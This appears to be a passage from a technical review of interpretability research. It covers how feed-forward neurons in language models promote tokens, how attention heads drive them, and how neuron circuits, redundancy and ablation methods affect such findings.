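Macocco and colleagues looked for the weights that make outlier dimensions large. Pythia-12b has 5,120 dimensions, 36 of which are outliers. Of the 39 unusually large entries in $\beta$, 20 are in outlier dimensions. The largest directions in the output weights of the last feed-forward layer also overlap with the outlier dimensions. Llama3-8b has no $\beta$, and the overlap appeared only in its feed-forward weights. This suggests that feed-forward neurons together supply a roughly constant push towards common tokens, but Macocco and colleagues didn't trace it to individual neurons.

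A bias may also give entropy neurons an indirect preference for certain tokens. When an entropy neuron makes the normalisation divide by a larger number, every contribution to the logits shrinks except that of $\beta$, so the prediction moves towards the one $\beta$ alone would give. If $\beta$ favours common tokens, the neuron moves predictions towards the unigram distribution. This might help explain why Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small changed the distance from the unigram distribution more than token frequency neurons did. They did not test this explanation, and making a prediction less confident can reduce that distance even without a bias.

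### Does firing everywhere mean promoting one token everywhere?

Firing almost everywhere doesn't make a neuron an unconditional promoter, because its activation can still vary a lot in strength. For the seven neurons in GPT-2 Small, Balogh reports the share of positions at which they exceed various thresholds, averaged over the seven:

| Activation above | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.2% |
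| 0.1 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.9% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% |

A typical neuron of the seven has an activation above 1.0 at about a quarter of positions and below 0.1 at another quarter. Before the final normalisation, its contribution to any token's logit is therefore at least ten times as large at the first set of positions as at the second. This is too much variation for a constant promoter. For the neuron to be a context-conditioned promoter of a particular token, the variation would also have to follow the positions where that token is the target, and neither of Balogh's papers measures this.

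A token can be promoted constantly even if no single neuron fires everywhere. Several neurons that are active at different positions can write in the same direction, so their sum stays steady while each one varies. The steady push of the outlier dimensions could come from such a group, from a few neurons whose activations rarely change, or from a bias.

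## What switches a neuron on, and whether it acts alone

A neuron's activation depends on the residual stream, so a context-conditioned promoter needs some earlier component to write a signal there when its token fits the context. Tracing the activation upstream can identify that component. It can also show that several neurons together produce a specific prediction, even if none of them is very specific alone.

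### Where the variation comes from

A neuron's input splits into contributions just as a logit does. Apart from constants, the pre-activation of neuron $i$ in GPT-2 at position $x$ is

$$q_i(x)=\frac{1}{\rho(x)}\Bigl(e(x)+\sum_h o_h(x)+\sum_m f_m(x)\Bigr)\cdot k_i .$$

Here $e(x)$ is the embedding of the current token and its position, $o_h(x)$ is the output of attention head $h$, $f_m(x)$ is the output of an earlier feed-forward layer, and $\rho(x)$ is the scale that the normalisation divides by. The input weights $k_i$ include the normalisation's gain.

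If two texts have the same current token at the same position, $e(x)$ is identical in both. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so any difference in the neuron's activation must begin with an attention head, even if feed-forward layers then pass that difference on. If the activation varies while the current token and its position stay fixed, this is evidence that some head responds to the earlier text.

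Gibson used this idea to find the context-sensitive neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small. He fixed the current token as " the", halfway through the longest text the model accepts, and calculated how much each vocabulary token elsewhere in the text would add to a neuron's pre-activation through the heads with broad attention. He then scored each neuron by its twentieth-largest contribution in absolute value, so that a few odd tokens couldn't give a neuron a high score. These neurons are far from the output, so the method is little help in finding which tokens they promote.

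A large contribution from a head doesn't by itself explain why a neuron is specific. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the pre-activation at target positions and 2.9 elsewhere, while a second head adds 0.8 at targets and −1.2 elsewhere. The second head accounts for 2.0 of the difference between target and off-target positions and the first for only 0.1, even though the first looks almost four times as important on a single target prompt.

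### From attention heads to next-token neurons

Neo and colleagues traced 200 next-token neurons in GPT-2 Large back to the attention heads that activate them. These neurons are in late layers and have high congruence scores. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile and, for each neuron, kept the twenty that activated it most strongly. They then shortened each prompt from the beginning as far as they could while keeping 80% of that activation, and discarded any still longer than 100 tokens.

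They scored every head that could influence the neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. They called a head active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average. To find heads that distinguish contexts, they selected those active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's prompts.

One attention head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "will be available as early as" but not in "other kinds of work, such as". A neuron can respond to several contexts, each through a different head. The neuron for "number" has one head for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another for identification numbers, as in "passport number".

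#### Testing the explanations

Neo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts for each head and asked it to describe what activated the head. GPT-4 then had to predict, from the description alone, whether the head would be active on each of ten new prompts that strongly activated the neuron. If TP and FP are its correct and incorrect "active" answers, and TN and FN its correct and incorrect "inactive" answers, the score is

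$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right).$$

The paper calls the two fractions the true positive and true negative rates, but as printed they are the shares of "active" and "inactive" answers that were right. Random guessing scores about 0.5 under either definition.

Descriptions based on twenty prompts scored 0.575 on average, slightly higher than those based on ten (0.571) or thirty (0.565). A typical description was therefore only a little better than a guess, although some heads scored much higher. The scoring rule can also reward GPT-4 for giving the same answer to all ten prompts. One fraction is then undefined and the other becomes the score, so answering "active" every time earns 0.7 when the head is active on seven.

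The researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, and the scores skewed low. They also tested two smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, and all four had higher average scores than the random baseline. GPT-4 consistently failed on heads that were active when a phrase was about to repeat. It tended to describe these prompts as longer or more complex, often because of how the researchers had shortened them.

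They then zero-ablated the heads. The token's probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't, and the difference was highly significant in all three GPT-2 models. But the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. The researchers attribute this to other heads with the same function or to self-repair. They measured the token's probability and not the neuron's activation, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the head also influenced the token without going through the neuron.

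#### What this leaves open about specificity

The active and inactive prompts all activate the neuron strongly, so comparing them shows which heads supply the activation in different contexts but can't show that the neuron is inactive elsewhere. Even a neuron with nearly constant activation could have different heads contributing on different prompts.

The threshold for an active head is also relative. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 2% of heads would exceed it on each prompt, however weakly they affected the neuron. For a neuron in layer 31, that would be about 15 of the 640 heads that can reach it. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the highest activations. Testing specificity would require cases where the neuron's token is unlikely to come next, which they suggest studying as part of the rest of the activation range.

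### A head and a neuron for grammatical number

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, examined how Google's Gemma 2B chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

Neuron 2069 contributed more than any other neuron in layer 13 to the logit difference between singular and plural verb forms. It promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when its activation is negative. The output of attention head 7, which runs before the neuron in the same layer, had a negative dot product with the neuron's linear input weights for singular subjects and a positive one for plural subjects, so the head's signal has the right sign in each case.

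The head's outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along a single direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences, then added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to the plural verb. Subtracting the direction from the head's output in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. The most likely predictions other than verbs hardly changed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

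This is stronger evidence of context dependence than agreement across prompts that all activate the neuron, because changing the subject reverses the signal. But the steering test changed the head's whole output, and several later feed-forward layers also contribute to the choice, so the test shows that the signal matters but not how much of its effect passes through neuron 2069. Every prompt also called for a verb, so the neuron could still promote verbs where none belongs.

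### How weakly specific neurons add up

Neurons' contributions to a logit add up, so different neurons can raise a token above different competitors. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logits of all state capitals when the next word should be a capital, and another adds 3 to the logits of all places in Texas when the text is about Texas. The model chooses between four tokens whose logits are otherwise equal: " Austin", " Houston", " Albany" and " apple".

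| Context | Added to " Austin" | Added to " Houston" | Added to " Albany" | Probability of " Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital, in Texas | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| A place in Texas | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A capital | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If " Austin" is correct only in the first context and all four contexts are equally common, each neuron has a precision of 50% for " Austin". Each also promotes a wrong token as much as the right one, which Rai and colleagues would call noisy promotion. But the capital neuron raises " Austin" relative to " Houston", the Texas neuron raises it relative to " Albany", and together they put it clearly ahead only where it is correct.

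Many neurons that are each weakly specific to the same context can also add up to a much more specific total. Suppose each of 25 neurons contributes on average 0.2 logits more at target positions than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. If the contributions are normally distributed, each neuron alone has an AUC of 0.64. If they also vary independently, their sum averages 5 logits more at target positions, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, and has an AUC of 0.96.

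The improvement shrinks if the neurons' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2 between the neurons within each group of positions, the AUC of the sum falls to about 0.77. So a collection of weak promoters is specific only if their off-target contributions aren't too strongly correlated. Measuring the specificity of the summed contribution shows this directly, which averaging the individual neurons' scores does not.

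### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for a behaviour. Many researchers build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders because they expect individual neurons to be too hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits built from neurons need to be larger than circuits built from these features.

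They used Llama-3.1-8B and four kinds of sentence that require a singular or plural verb. On 300 pairs of sentences per kind, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the logit difference between the two forms. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, mean-ablated the rest, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. If $m(C)$ is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that with every neuron mean-ablated, then

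$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole effect. The researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the other neurons. In that test, a value near 0 means that the circuit contains everything important.

About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, counting the same neuron at two positions as two. Circuits built from autoencoder features needed about as many units. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so verb agreement in these sentences depends on a very small share of them, but far more than one. Some of these neurons, in the middle layers, respond to whether the subject is singular or plural, and others, in the last few layers, affect the choice of verb.

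#### Constant neurons in a traced circuit

The ranking method matters for the distinction between the two kinds of promoter. Let $g_i$ be the estimated change in the measured quantity per unit of a neuron's activation. With a pair of opposite texts $x$ and $x'$, Arora and colleagues score a neuron as

$$\bigl(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\bigr)\,g_i,$$

but without a partner text, they use $a_i(x)\,g_i$. The paired score measures the difference between contexts, and the unpaired score measures the total contribution. For the invented neurons A and B from earlier sections, with a target position and an off-target position as the pair, the paired scores are 1.9 and 0.1, while the unpaired scores are both 2.0.

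In their later experiments without pairs, Arora and colleagues had to remove twelve neurons by hand because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. They describe them as always activated and unlikely to provide information about the task. The twelve neurons come from layers 2 to 23, and Arora and colleagues don't report which tokens they promote, so the neurons may act as constant inputs to later layers rather than promote a token everywhere.

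#### The "say a capital" neuron

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed substantially, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. One group relates to Texas, another to giving a capital as the answer, and a third to "Austin".

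Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name a different state's capital. Much as in the invented example above, some neurons promote the right kind of answer and others promote the right place.

The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group is neuron 8079 in layer 23. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 on 50 questions about state capitals, and measured the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

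One neuron can thus have a large effect even within a circuit of hundreds. But this neuron affects the choice between a capital and a state, not between Austin and other capitals, so it isn't specific to one token. Because every question asked for a capital, the experiment doesn't show whether the neuron promotes capitals in other contexts.

### Testing groups at each prediction

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer with the greatest estimated influence on the model's top prediction. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into "communities" of at most 128 neurons.

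They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. Each test measures the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and its prediction after zero ablation. All three tests must succeed on the same prompt and in the same layers.

| Test | What they ablate in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all neurons except a few that are "always on" | at least 0.7 |
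| Sufficiency | all neurons except the community and those "always on" | at most 0.2 |

If the model were certain of a token, halving its probability would give a divergence of 0.69, so the first two tests require substantial damage. The third would allow the probability to fall from 1 to about 0.82.

At least one community passed on 10.3% of prompts. In a smaller comparison, real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and control communities with shuffled members covered 2.9%. The 10.3% total doesn't support the idea that every prediction depends on a small group, though the search may have missed some groups.

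The "always on" neurons were among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues removed 17 of them from the communities but left them active during the sufficiency tests. Three of the four neurons they name are also among the twelve that Arora and colleagues removed by hand, although the two teams used different model versions and methods.

#### Communities of both kinds

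Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort 5,281 communities by function, and two of the categories closely match the two kinds of promoter. Communities in the first promote the same token after related triggers. Those in the second, "context-independent token bias", promote a token in contexts with nothing relevant in common, sometimes where that token is wrong. In an earlier manual review of 1,378 communities, about 5% belonged to the second category.

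That figure is a rough guide at best, because the search had already removed the "always on" neurons. The language model also received only prompts where the group passed the tests. A group can promote a token everywhere but make a decisive difference in only a few places, so we can't tell from these prompts how widely it acts. The researchers warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

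### What redundancy hides

Removing one neuron at a time can be misleading, as shown by the six-neuron community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six neurons and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community passed the tests. Throughout, they ablated the other neurons in the same layers, except the "always on" ones. The most influential member of the community is neuron 11888 in layer 14.

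| Members of the community left active | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except neuron 11888 and a neuron in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Neuron 11888 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 reduces the divergence by almost 3.9 when it acts alone, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Removing neurons one at a time would have made all six seem unimportant. But in a community that copies names from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

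Some of this redundancy may come from how it is measured. Suppose a token's log-odds would be −1 without two neurons, each of which adds 4.

| | Log-odds | Probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 7 | 0.999 | |
| One removed | 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 |
| Both removed | −1 | 0.269 | 1.31 |

Removing either neuron barely affects the loss, but removing both raises it by 1.31, thirteen times the sum of the separate effects. The neurons look like substitutes even though their contributions to the log-odds add. The same could happen with neurons active after "an", where a model normally assigns almost all its probability to a vowel coming next. KL divergence can't distinguish this additive case from true substitution, in which a later component needs only one of several inputs, so removing one doesn't change even the log-odds.

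Mean ablation can also make a neuron that promotes a token only in certain contexts look like one that promotes it everywhere, if other neurons make up for its loss at target positions. Mean-ablating all of these neurons together avoids this mistake.

### Does a group carry anything specific?

Removing a group of neurons can change a model's answer even when the group's activity has little to do with the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) compared four ways of replacing neurons' activations in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters: zero ablation, mean ablation, resampling from another prompt, and patching from a chosen prompt. For each group of twelve neurons, Yavuz measured the effect of changing each of the 4,096 possible subsets at only the last position of the prompt.

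The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. Zero-ablating the chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the correct letter's lead over the other by 27%, while removing twelve random neurons had no effect. Ablating the same neurons had similar effects on reworded questions and reduced the lead by 24% on ten new ones.

The group looked important and reliable by the usual standards, but mean ablation and resampling from other capital questions barely changed the lead. This was because the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from the neuron's average by only 0.12. Comparing the group with random neurons had shown that it mattered, but only substituting activations from other questions showed that its content didn't depend on the question.

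These neurons don't seem to simply promote a letter either. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options to make the other letter correct. A constant direct boost to "A" would help when A was correct and hurt when B was. The neuron's steady output probably helps through later layers or the normalisation instead.

#### Groups tied to particular questions

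The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz patched in activations from the simpler question of who the main character is, to see whether the model would answer "Simba" instead. The analysis included only questions that the model normally answered correctly with a clear lead.

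| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching twelve neurons reversed the preference | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that did so, depending on the question | 1–6 neurons | 1–8 neurons | 1–7 neurons |
| Reversed questions where two separate subsets each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Reduction in the correct answer's lead, same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
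| Reduction in the correct answer's lead, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the intermediate answer. Random neurons never had this effect.

Within each group, the neurons' separate effects on the lead were roughly additive. Their sum, scaled down by about 20%, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. These neurons were less redundant than the "an" community, perhaps because Yavuz measured logits, which don't level off as probabilities do. Whether a small subset could reverse an answer also depended on the starting lead. Separate subsets could each do so on 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits but on only 4 of 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results.

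The groups worked almost as well on reworded versions of their own question and had only a weak effect on other questions (last two rows of the table). They are therefore much more specific than the group in the first experiment. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question still reduced the correct answer's lead by 85–92%, roughly half as much as patching from the matching simpler question. A large part of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the correct answer, whether or not the new activations are related to the intermediate answer.
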